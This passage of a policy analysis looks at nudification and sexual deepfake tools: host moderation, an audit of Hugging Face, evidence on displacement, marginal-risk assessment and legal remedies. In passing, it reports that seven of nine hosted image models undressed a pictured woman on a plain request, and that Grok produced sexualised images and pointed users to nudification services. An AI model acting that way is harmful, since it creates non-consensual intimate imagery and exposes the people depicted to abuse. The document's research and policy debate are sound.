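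GitHub was stricter with the "undressing" app of 2019. Its creator withdrew it after a public outcry, but other programmers reconstructed the code and posted it on GitHub. GitHub quickly removed their versions under its rules against obscene content. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023, so either GitHub had missed them or people had uploaded them again.

In April 2024 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, proposed a rule on deepfake tools. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) argued that research on synthetic media should happen in the open, but that the site could not tolerate tools designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or spread disinformation. During the public consultation, a GitHub employee said the rule would not affect general-purpose image generators such as Stable Diffusion. One user objected that developers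 of abusive tools would market them as something else, and suggested targeting the images instead.

The current version, GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, partly answers this objection. It covers projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the creation of NCII or CSAM, and GitHub considers how a project is configured as well as how its author markets it. A program that came with settings for removing clothes could therefore break the rule even if its description mentioned only fashion. A general image editor that can undress people would probably comply if its author never mentioned this use. The rule also covers violent extremist propaganda, but it no longer lists disinformation, so it does little against political deepfakes.

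*An Ecosystem of Exploitation* (2024), by the American campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation, reports that the rule took effect in May 2024 and that GitHub then removed several projects, including the most popular program for making sexual deepfakes. Before the removal, the group had noted that users had copied this program more than 8,700 times on GitHub alone. Deleting a public project on GitHub does not automatically delete the copies in other people's accounts, so a host that wants to remove a tool has to search for those as well.

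Hosts can remove political satire as quickly as sexual deepfake tools, but they have been less consistent about political fakes. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that in 2023 Hugging Face removed models that made China's president appear to sing, while similar models of President Biden stayed online. In one case, the company relied on a ban on political uses in the licence of some underlying software. It later said that a rights holder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were behind the request. Chinese authorities had sent GitHub similar requests in 2021, and GitHub apparently declined to remove the projects worldwide.

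### The audit of Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit, which AI Forensics published on 28 July 2026, examined models that Hugging Face runs for visitors. It covered the code of the Spaces, what the models behind them could do, and the requests people sent.

For the code review, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They used a language model to review the code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only about 15 (3 per cent) checked their output, and none checked the user's text or photograph. Those that checked output usually relied on the classifier supplied with Stable Diffusion, which home users can leave out but visitors to a Space can't.

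The language model may have misread some of the code. Reviewing code also misses protections outside it, such as filters run by another company whose service handles a Space's requests. The 3 per cent therefore covers only precautions taken by the Spaces' authors, and the share of Spaces with some protection may be higher.

To find out whether the missing filters mattered, the researchers tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her, and seven did. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that the researchers didn't try the indirect wording that had worked on Grok. The other two models might therefore have done the same if the researchers had tried harder. Nine models are too few to represent the whole site, but a large share of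 visitors presumably use the most prominent ones.

The researchers then set up image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people asked for. These Spaces never produced a picture and returned an error message instead. In a week they received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages, which another AI model classified. The numbers in the last column follow from the published percentages:

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
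|---|---|---|
| All distinct requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Of these, requests about women | 95% | 622 |
| Sexual requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

In a follow-up paper, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) estimated that up to 4.5 per cent of all requests targeted children, slightly below the 4.9 per cent that the table implies. Only about 4 per cent of the requests concerned recognisable public figures, so a list of protected people like the one ElevenLabs uses would have helped few of the people in these pictures.

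These percentages describe the people who happened to find the researchers' Spaces, who may not be typical. Someone whose request ChatGPT or Gemini has just refused has more reason to try an unknown tool than someone who wants to remove the background from a photograph, which many familiar tools can do. The researchers recorded no account details, so a few persistent users could have sent many of the requests. The error message may also have led people to reword a request and try again, and each new wording would count separately.

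Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. This is reasonable for Spaces that are advertised that way, but the share might well be smaller for an established general-purpose editor.

The classification is also uncertain, because the researchers checked some of the AI model's decisions by hand but did not publish its error rate. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people or whether those people had consented. Even if only half of the 655 requests concerned real people who had not consented, that would be more than 300 attempts in one week on Spaces that nobody had promoted.

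### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face told Wired that there was a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and that it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform was not technically possible.

In a letter of 30 July, posted by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to justify this. She asked whether it had ever tried such filtering and what had prevented it. She also asked how many Spaces it had identified as capable of making NCII, how many it had removed, and how a person shown in such an image could report the tool that made it. She set a deadline of 20 August, but by early December Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer or announced a change to its content policy.

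Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, also acted on the audit by referring Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online.

Hugging Face has continued to remove individual models without explaining its decisions. In October it took down a language model marketed for cyberattacks but left others with similar descriptions online. Stokel-Walker (2026) asked why in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, but the company did not respond. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the site a much richer owner, which makes it harder to argue that it can't afford moderation.

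The technical argument has some merit. A Space can run almost any program, so Hugging Face can't assume that all Spaces receive requests or return pictures in the same way. But Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83 per cent of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time built their web pages with the same software, Gradio, which Hugging Face has owned since 2021. The company could presumably add an optional filter to Gradio, or require one for Spaces that edit photographs of people. Some developers would remove the filter, but Hugging Face could treat its removal as a reason to examine the Space more closely.

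### Testing hosted models automatically

Bouchaud and Faddoul propose that hosts test Spaces by using them as a visitor would. Most Spaces built with Gradio accept requests from other programs, so a testing program can submit a picture of a clothed person, ask the Space to undress them, and examine the output.

Detecting nudity in the result is not enough, because a Space that draws naked people who don't exist is not producing NCII. The program also has to check whether the person in the output is still recognisable as the one in the original picture. Face-recognition software does this by turning each face into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. The test flags a Space only if

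face similarity ≥ t and sexual-content score ≥ u,

where t and u are thresholds that the host chooses. Raising t reduces false alarms but misses Spaces that alter the face slightly. Free software already exists for both measurements.

AI Forensics built such a system and by August 2026 had used it to find several Spaces that could undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that a standard nudity detector misses some degrading requests that leave the person dressed, and that Spaces that don't use Gradio need another method. The test also can't compare faces when a Space makes sexual images of a celebrity from a name alone, since there is no original picture, so they suggest adding celebrity recognition.

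They published neither error rates nor costs, so it is not yet clear how well the system would work across the whole site. Suppose that a host tested 10,000 image-editing Spaces, of which 1,000 could produce NCII, and that the test caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 900 Spaces correctly and 450 incorrectly, so staff would have to check the flags to find the third that were false alarms. The computing would probably cost little compared with the staff time. Five requests to each Space, at an assumed four cents per picture, would cost $2,000. The host would have to repeat the test regularly, because developers can change their code at any time, and vary the pictures, so that developers couldn't program a Space to detect the test and block only those requests.

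The host also has to decide what to do after a positive result. Seven of the nine leading models complied with a plain request, so an accurate test would flag many ordinary image editors along with tools made for abuse. Deleting all of them would deprive many people of useful software. For a Space, the host could instead require an output filter and switch the Space off if its author refused. GitHub's approach of judging purpose would still help the host decide which tools to delete outright.

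Stored files are harder to test. The host would first have to load each adapter into a suitable base model and guess which words activate it. If the adapter depicts a private person, the host may also have no photograph of that person to compare with the output.

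## How much abuse a restriction prevents when older tools remain

Deleting a nudification tool from a website doesn't stop the people who have already downloaded it. Image models good enough for sexual deepfakes have been public since 2022, and users save copies of models that hosts remove, as they did with Civitai's models of real people. The main objection to new limits is therefore that they burden honest users and change nothing for abusers, who already have the tools.

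Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept much of this. They think nobody can realistically stop popular image models from spreading, because many run on a phone or a laptop. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would go on misusing the existing ones. But they do consider it feasible and justified to act against models adapted specifically for making NCII. Their support for such action is notable because some of them worked for companies that publish or host models, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

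Kamachee and colleagues call the objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that it accounts for only the most determined abusers. Other people take the easiest route, and many of them are minors with little technical skill, so each extra step leads some to give up. Safeguards also keep abusive uses from seeming normal and make it easier to write laws against deliberately removing them.

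### Do abusers take the easiest route?

There is some evidence that young people who make deepfake nudes find the tools through mainstream platforms. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) describes a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States. Seven per cent knew someone who, as a minor, had made deepfake nudes of another minor. According to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 2 per cent admitted making such images, and most of these had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. But 2 per cent is only about 24 people, and the survey didn't cover older adults.

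The marketing of nudification services also suggests that many customers wouldn't look very hard for them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools in the autumn of 2025. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research firm Graphika, describes a network of about 45,000 probably automated X accounts that posted more than 74,000 messages promoting a single service. Operators would presumably advertise less if customers were determined to find the services anyway.

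The surge on Grok is stronger evidence. Nudification sites and open models were already available in December 2025, yet sexualised images of women multiplied once users could request them from Grok in a reply on X. Some of these users may have switched from other tools, and many of the images were milder than a typical nudification site's output. Still, most of these users probably wouldn't have gone to such a site otherwise. The surge shows that abuse grows when it becomes easier, but making it harder again may not fully reverse the increase, because people who have started making these images may look for another tool.

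People without the skills to make a deepfake can also ask someone else to make it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read 1,000 opening posts from the sexual requests section of a large anonymous message board. In 86 per cent of them, the user asked for a sexual deepfake. Most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Other users then made and posted the images. These requests support the claim that many people won't or can't run a model themselves, but they also show how one person with an old model can supply many others.

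### The comparison with online piracy

Kamachee and colleagues rely largely on research into pirated films and books for evidence that obstacles reduce total abuse. They cite a finding that removing pirate links from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. In a memo for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, the piracy researcher Michael Smith gives only the higher figure, "more than 14 percent", which comes from a study of e-books by Imke Reimers. He says there that Reimers studied the removal of some, but not all, pirate links from search results. But in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written for the US Senate, Smith puts the increase at 15 per cent and says that the takedown notices went to the websites hosting the books. If so, the study is more comparable to Hugging Face deleting models than to Google hiding them.

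The same rise in legal sales can accompany a small or a large fall in piracy, depending on how much piracy there was before. Suppose a book sells 1,000 copies and people pirate it 10,000 times. A 14 per cent rise means 140 more sales, so even if every new buyer would otherwise have pirated the book, piracy has fallen by only 1.4 per cent. If people had pirated it 500 times, the same assumption would give a fall of 28 per cent.

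Pirates also have a legal alternative, such as subscribing to Netflix, but there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate who hasn't agreed to it. Someone who loses access to one nudification tool must give up or find another, and the piracy figures don't indicate how many would do each. Pirates also need a source for each new film, while someone who finds a working nudification tool can use it on any number of people.

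Smith's research on blocked websites is more useful here because it compares narrow restrictions with broad ones. When British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, a leading piracy site, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites, used copies of it or got around the block. But when the providers blocked 19 sites at once, Smith reports in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, former users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming by 12 per cent on average, though he told the Senate that the figure was 8 per cent. The heaviest users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour most, which suggests that the blocks caused the change. If deepfake tools work in the same way, removing one will achieve little, but removing most of the easy ones at about the same time could reduce the total amount of abuse.

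### What happened after shutdowns

Several restrictions on sexual deepfakes came close together in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider cut it off. Civitai also banned AI models that depict real people in May.

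Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied how the vote and the shutdown affected three other websites. For each section containing sexual deepfakes, they estimated what would have happened without the two events. They did this with a synthetic control, the weighted mix of the site's other sexual sections that had most closely matched the section's weekly activity before the vote. They then repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had affected those instead, and ranked the sections by how much each differed from its estimate.

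| Website and section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| First website, fakes and AI | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Second website, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Second website, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Second website, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Message board, sexual requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity rose clearly in three of the five sections and fell clearly in none. The section on the first website averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study, so an extra 737 is a large increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the shutdown mainly moved activity to other websites.

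The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The closed site had gathered about 49,000 posts in roughly seven years, or about 130 a week. The increase on the first website alone was more than five times that rate. People moving from the closed site can explain only a small part of the growth, unless that site had become much busier by the end or many of its viewers began posting elsewhere. Better tools may explain more. Capable open video models came out in 2025 and would have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

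The timing is also uncertain. On the first website, posts began to rise in March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and well before the vote. An outage took the message board offline for 11 days in April. On the second website, users label their own posts, so some may have stopped using "fakes" or "celebrities". The study is good evidence that the vote and the shutdown didn't cause a visible fall on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused a rise. Because it measured the sharing of images rather than access to the tools, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were removing anything, it can't show what a well-enforced limit on tools would do.

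Traffic to nudification sites is more direct evidence about tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several such sites and announced in June 2025 that ten were offline (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). The city attorney later told Indicator that the number had reached 11, "at least in California" (*San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). But Indicator found that ten of the leading sites together received more than ten million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. One of them received more than twice its previous monthly average.

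This may well be displacement, but the count covers only sites that were still open. If customers of the closed sites moved to the ten leading sites, traffic to those ten could rise while total traffic fell. The count also leaves out apps and messaging bots, and a visit doesn't necessarily produce an image. To measure the effect of the shutdowns, researchers would also need figures for the closed sites and an estimate of how fast the market would have grown without the shutdowns.

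Investigators who follow these services agree that they recover quickly. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos found in July 2025 that some had shut down but the industry as a whole had adapted. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Patane also found operators adapting, by using several web addresses for one service and replacing explicit advertisements with vaguer ones. Patane also saw Grok give X users the names of nudification services and links to them when they asked which app had made an altered picture. Some of these users may have been promoting the services rather than looking for one.

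Research on earlier American laws also found displacement. In 2018, two large websites for sex advertisements closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. A study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites rose significantly within months. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports a larger seizure in September 2026, of sites with AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people. That case could be a better test because it removed many sites at once, as the broader piracy blocks did, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of its effect.

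### Marginal risk in six steps

Whether older tools are good enough depends on what an abuser wants to do. Kapoor and colleagues propose a method for assessing the marginal risk of an open model, compared with closed models or older technology. They borrowed its structure from computer security, and it has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
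2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever the models add.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse, including voice-cloning scams, disinformation and NCII, and found that six of the seven assessments were incomplete. Those six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the harm, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

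Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and concluded that open models add considerably to the risk. Perpetrators are typically individuals or online groups who target acquaintances and public figures. They could already use Photoshop, and in 2020 researchers reported that a simple bot on a messaging app had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models add to the harm because people can remove their safeguards and fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and others can then use the fine-tuned model without any skill. Existing defences mostly target distribution. One service, for example, helps platforms remove known images. But defence is difficult because a single image can spread through private or encrypted channels. NTIA reached a similar conclusion about the risk, partly because the volume and speed of production could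 overwhelm moderators and the police.

The same steps lead to a different answer for voice fraud. A criminal needs to convince one person for a few minutes, and impostors managed this before voice cloning existed. Cloning makes the call more convincing, but a criminal can clone a voice without an open model, because several commercial services have weak consent checks, as Consumer Reports found. While such services are available, another open voice model may add little for an ordinary fraudster, although it lets a careful one avoid leaving an account and logs. Some defences also work whatever the source of the voice. A relative can hang up and call back on a known number, and a bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

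That answer depends on commercial services staying lax about consent. If they all began to check it properly, more fraudsters would turn to open models, and each new open release would matter more. The two restrictions therefore support each other. Limits on open voice models do little while commercial services are easy to misuse, and stricter checks on those services prevent less fraud if good open models are available.

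Political fakes usually have to reach many people to do harm. NTIA noted in 2024 that some researchers saw distribution, rather than the cost of production, as the main obstacle to disinformation. A political campaign or a foreign government can pay for editors, actors or a commercial tool, so free software makes less difference to it than to a teenager. A deepfake of Ukraine's President Zelensky circulated widely in 2022, before the first powerful open image model was released. A president can deny a fake on national television, but a local candidate whom few journalists cover may struggle to correct one, as may anyone faked in a recording that appears the night before a vote. NTIA's assessment is also more than two years old, and the agency expected the risk from open models to grow as they improved.

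Open models seem to add more to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) than to other kinds of abuse, for two reasons. The main closed services try to refuse requests for NCII, so an open model provides something that is otherwise hard to get. The victim can also suffer even if only a few classmates see the image or everyone knows it is fake.

Judging each release against existing tools can miss how small increases in abuse accumulate. If five successive models each increased abuse by 10 per cent, each increase might seem too small to justify a restriction, but together they would increase abuse by 61 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an assessor could also consider what would happen if developers held back a whole generation of models. They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits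 and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a share *a* of all abuse uses the route that a restriction closes, and that a share *s* of that abuse moves to other tools. Total abuse then falls by

a × (1 − s).

If 80 per cent of abuse uses the restricted route and 60 per cent of that moves elsewhere, total abuse falls by 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 per cent. These numbers are illustrative. NTIA says open models generate most CSAM and NCII, but it gives no percentage, and none of the studies above measured *s*.

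| Share using the route (a) | Share that moves elsewhere (s) | Fall in total abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 32% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 4% |

The objection that similar models already exist is in effect a claim that *s*, the share of blocked abuse that moves to other tools, is close to 100 per cent. This is plausible when one of many similar sites closes, as with The Pirate Bay. But *s* probably falls as a restriction covers a larger share of abuse (*a*), because fewer easy tools remain to move to. Doubling *a* could therefore more than double the restriction's effect.

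The formula applies only if people who move make as many images as before. If they make *k* times as many, the fall becomes a × (1 − s × k). With the same 80 and 60 per cent, if people who move from a filtered service to an unfiltered model make one and a half times as many images, the fall shrinks from 32 to 8 per cent. If *k* is above about 1.67, total abuse rises. Image counts also don't measure severity, so a restriction that pushed people from swimsuit pictures to explicit video could do more harm than the totals suggest.

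For an unreleased model, *a* is zero because nobody uses it, so the formula gives a fall of zero. This is correct for existing abuse, which withholding the model doesn't reduce, but withholding it may prevent an increase. Suppose abusers make 1,000 fakes a month with existing tools. They would switch to a new model for 500 of these, and the model would also attract new users who make another 300 because it is much easier to use. Withholding it keeps the monthly total at 1,000 instead of 1,300. If a rival publishes an equally good model four months later, the delay has prevented 1,200 fakes, assuming people would have adopted the first model immediately.

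The new model might also be more realistic without attracting any new users. Withholding it would then prevent no fakes, but the 500 that would have been made with it would be less convincing, or would be still images instead of videos. The rise in AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025 suggests that such an improvement can matter a great deal. Offenders had been able to make realistic still images for years, but such videos were rare until better video models appeared. Older tools were evidently no substitute for these models, so the argument that abusers already have what they need was much weaker for video in 2024 than for still images.

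## What restrictions cost and how they compare with other remedies

Withholding a video model may prevent some deepfakes, but it also keeps the model from film-makers, researchers and everyone else with a lawful use for it. No one seems to have measured this loss for image, video or voice models, so the case for openness relies on examples and on figures for open software in general.

### What people gain from open models

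In deepfake research, for example, Abdalla and colleagues could test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning because Stable Diffusion's weights were public. With a closed model, only the owner could have run that experiment, and it might not have published a bad result.

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its 2024 report, warns that restrictions could slow research on safety, bias and how models work internally, and could drive investment and talent abroad. Its evidence is largely comments from companies, academics and campaigners. In one of the few specific examples, researchers used the weights of a language model, Mistral 7B, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Reducing the computing power needed would help a university with a small budget, but in an image model it would also help someone training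 an adapter to generate images of a classmate.

Public weights probably help deepfake detection too. Researchers need large numbers of fakes to train a detector, and a hosted service may refuse to make them or change its model partway through the project. But a detector trained only on fakes from open models may miss those from closed ones, and there seems to be no estimate of how much worse detectors would be without public weights. A developer could also give researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

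Running a model at home or in a hospital keeps pictures private because nobody has to upload them to a company. This privacy matters to a doctor with photographs of patients or a couple making sexual pictures of themselves, but it also protects abusers, because no company has logs of what they make. Medical uses don't always require open weights, though. OpenAI reported in 2024 that doctors had used Voice Engine, which it was withholding from the public, to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech.

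Open models may also help small companies compete with a few large ones. Stability AI told NTIA that open models lower costs for small businesses, and the software company Databricks said that prohibiting such models was the biggest risk it saw. Google acknowledged the benefits but warned that open models could accelerate harms such as deepfakes. All three companies had a commercial interest in whether open models are restricted.

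Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on the economic value of open-weight models is limited, so they use figures for related activities. A 2021 European Commission study they cite estimated that open science initiatives added €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP, and another study projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98 per cent more than in 2023. These figures are poor estimates of what a limit on deepfake tools would cost, since a rule against nudification software would affect almost none of this activity.

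Hawkins and colleagues' count of image models gives a better idea of how much the breadth of a restriction matters. About 13,300 of the variants they examined by hand were not evidently meant to depict an identifiable person. A host could keep these and delete the other 2,083, whereas withholding the base models would have prevented both groups. Many of the 13,300 may have been pornographic or trivial, and counting files doesn't measure their value. Still, the count supports NTIA's view that targeted restrictions have smaller downsides than broad ones.

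Restrictions cause real losses for art, satire and consensual adult work, but there are hardly any figures on how large those losses are. Nobody seems to know, for example, how many adult performers use these models to make pictures of themselves, or how many would stop if they had to use a hosted service.

### Proving consent

An adult performer making sexual pictures of herself and an abuser making them of someone else both need a model that can draw realistic bodies and reproduce a specific person's face. The important difference is whether the person shown agreed, which the picture does not record. A developer that removes a model's ability to generate nudity therefore stops both users, at least until someone restores it by fine-tuning, and may also make the model worse at life drawing or medical illustration.

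A limit on use can spare the performer only if she can prove that she consented. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, for a demanding standard of consent. It should be free, informed, explicit and specific to the context, so a woman who agrees to appear in a swimsuit advertisement has not agreed to a nude version of it. They want apps that edit pictures, video or audio of real people to obtain the consent of those depicted, except in art and satire. They would also exclude pictures of people who don't exist from the ban.

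Sora 2's enrolment procedure shows that a hosted service can do part of this, though it can't easily tell whether a partner pressured someone into agreeing. A similar service for adult work would also have to store performers' identities alongside their sexual pictures, so a leak could do serious harm. The exception for satire is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether a degrading picture of a politician is satire or abuse.

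People who run a model on their own computers can remove consent checks, so a strict consent rule would push lawful users towards hosted services. They would then lose the privacy that led some of them to choose a local model.

### Who should be responsible

In 2024, NTIA considered three policies for open model weights: restricting them, monitoring their risks, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring, with the government collecting and evaluating evidence and keeping the option of restricting some models later. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would cost public money and burden small companies, and that it might expose confidential information.

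The NTIA report is weak support for leaving deepfake tools unrestricted, because most of them were too small to fall within its scope. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report, and NTIA doesn't appear to have revised its advice since.

AlgorithmWatch wanted the EU to ban systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes easier to create, but only if they lack reasonable safeguards. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that no developer can guarantee that its safeguards will hold, so the law should not ban a system whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. Under their proposal, someone who strips the safeguards from an open model and builds an app on it would be liable, and the ban would apply to the app. This is fair to careful developers, but the person who stripped the safeguards is often anonymous. The proposal also leaves open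 what counts as considerable effort. Creţu and colleagues needed less than an hour of fine-tuning to undo most of the effect of a data filter. Depending on whether that counts, the ban could cover many open image models or very few.

By June 2026 AlgorithmWatch had become more critical. It joined the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) and seven other organisations in urging the European Parliament, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), to reject the package of amendments that contained the ban. They objected mainly that the package weakened and delayed other parts of the AI Act. They also considered the ban rushed and possibly too broad, with risks for sex workers, sexual health information, content moderation and security research. The ban's wording, they argued, emphasised whether a person or body part was identifiable, when the issue for adults was consent. In July the American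 technology blog Techdirt similarly complained that a Minnesota nudification ban, which xAI had asked a court to block, was too broad.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would make a model's openness depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Most models could stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones found to be low-risk under a credible standard. For a model above a set danger threshold, a developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use the model in a closed environment without obtaining the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any degree of openness.

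This would preserve much of the research benefit, though not private use by the public. But the proposal concerns highly capable general-purpose models, so to cover deepfakes, the standard would need a separate test of what a model can do to a real person's likeness. The proposal dates from July 2025. The version circulated as a research paper in February 2026 still described OpenAI's open-weight model as forthcoming, so it had apparently not been updated.

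*Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a paper from the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. It would make developers liable for negligence unless they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models making deepfakes, shown that people couldn't easily get around those steps, and kept illegal material out of the training data. Companies that offer models or rent out computing power would have to monitor customers and cut off abusers. The paper compares this to rules requiring banks to identify customers and look for money laundering. It also cites the precedent of satellite navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

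The February 2024 open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* made similar demands. Its signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers and distributors to be liable if their safeguards were too easy to bypass. Neither text seems to have a later version, and ControlAI has since campaigned mainly on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

Like Kamachee and colleagues, ControlAI sees the few companies that supply the technology as the best place to intervene. This argument is strongest for hosted services. The fake Biden call was made with a commercial voice-cloning service, and the company behind it would have had a reason to check consent more carefully if a victim could sue it for negligence. For open weights, the proposal comes close to a ban. *Combatting deepfakes* predicts that malicious users would be able to reach the technology only through services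 that can withdraw access, which would be impossible if anyone could download it. No published method reliably stops a persistent person from fine-tuning an image model, so a court would have to either treat most open releases as negligent or accept safeguards it knew were weak.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual deepfakes, takes a middle position. It finds that platforms need to act, but that this won't be enough unless providers coordinate. It also warns against making liability too broad, citing online age checks, which governments introduced to protect children but which have affected many other people.

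These groups disagree much less about software built for nudification than about general-purpose models. Banning nudification software would do little harm, because few people have a lawful use for it that an ordinary image editor wouldn't serve. It is harder to decide whether to restrict an ordinary editor that will also undress someone in a photo when asked.

### Punishing makers and sharers

Governments can also act against the people who make or share deepfakes, require platforms to remove them, or require labels on synthetic material. These remedies leave the models available, so they avoid most of the drawbacks described above, but they mostly take effect after someone has made a deepfake.

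| Remedy | When it acts | What it needs | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting models and tools | Before the fake exists | Cooperation from developers and hosts, or power over them | Recall copies or recognise consent |
| Punishing makers and sharers | Afterwards, though fear of punishment may deter others | An offender whom police can identify and reach | Undo the spread of an image |
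| Takedown duties | After publication | Someone to find and report the image, and a platform that obeys | Remove private or saved copies |
| Labelling | When the audience sees or hears the fake | A mark that survives copying, and software or people that notice it | Help a victim whose harm doesn't depend on deception |

The criminal part of the US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, covers both publishing a sexual deepfake and threatening to publish one. When the victim is an adult, publication is a crime only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it.

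The National Center on Sexual Exploitation reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the first conviction under the Act came in April 2026, when a 37-year-old man who had also harassed his victims by telephone and online pleaded guilty. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Removing one or two of these tools would hardly have stopped him, so prosecution was probably the better remedy in his case.

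In June 2026, American officials seized two web addresses that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes how Italian police alerted the Americans, who gathered evidence and passed it to France under an international treaty on cybercrime. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. Police can act across borders, but dealing with this one operation took the authorities of three countries, and they are unlikely to make the same effort for every victim who is not famous.

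Criminal penalties deter people only if they know the law and expect to be caught. *It Takes a Forum* quotes an anonymous user who wrote in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain and that British users were safe for now. The user had followed the law closely enough to discuss it but did not know that sharing such images without consent was already an offence under the Online Safety Act. Criminal penalties are also poorly suited to offenders as young as 14.

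Hosted services make it easier to catch offenders. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The developer of a downloaded model has no such record of what people make with it. Limits on open release can therefore help prosecutors even when they don't stop people from making the images, provided hosted services keep records and report what they find.

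Victims could also sue offenders for damages. In June 2026 NCOSE was still campaigning for the DEFIANCE Act, a US federal bill that would give people the right to sue those who distribute sexual deepfakes of them. Victims don't need a prosecutor to sue, but they have to identify the offender, and the offender has to be able to pay.

### Takedown and its first results

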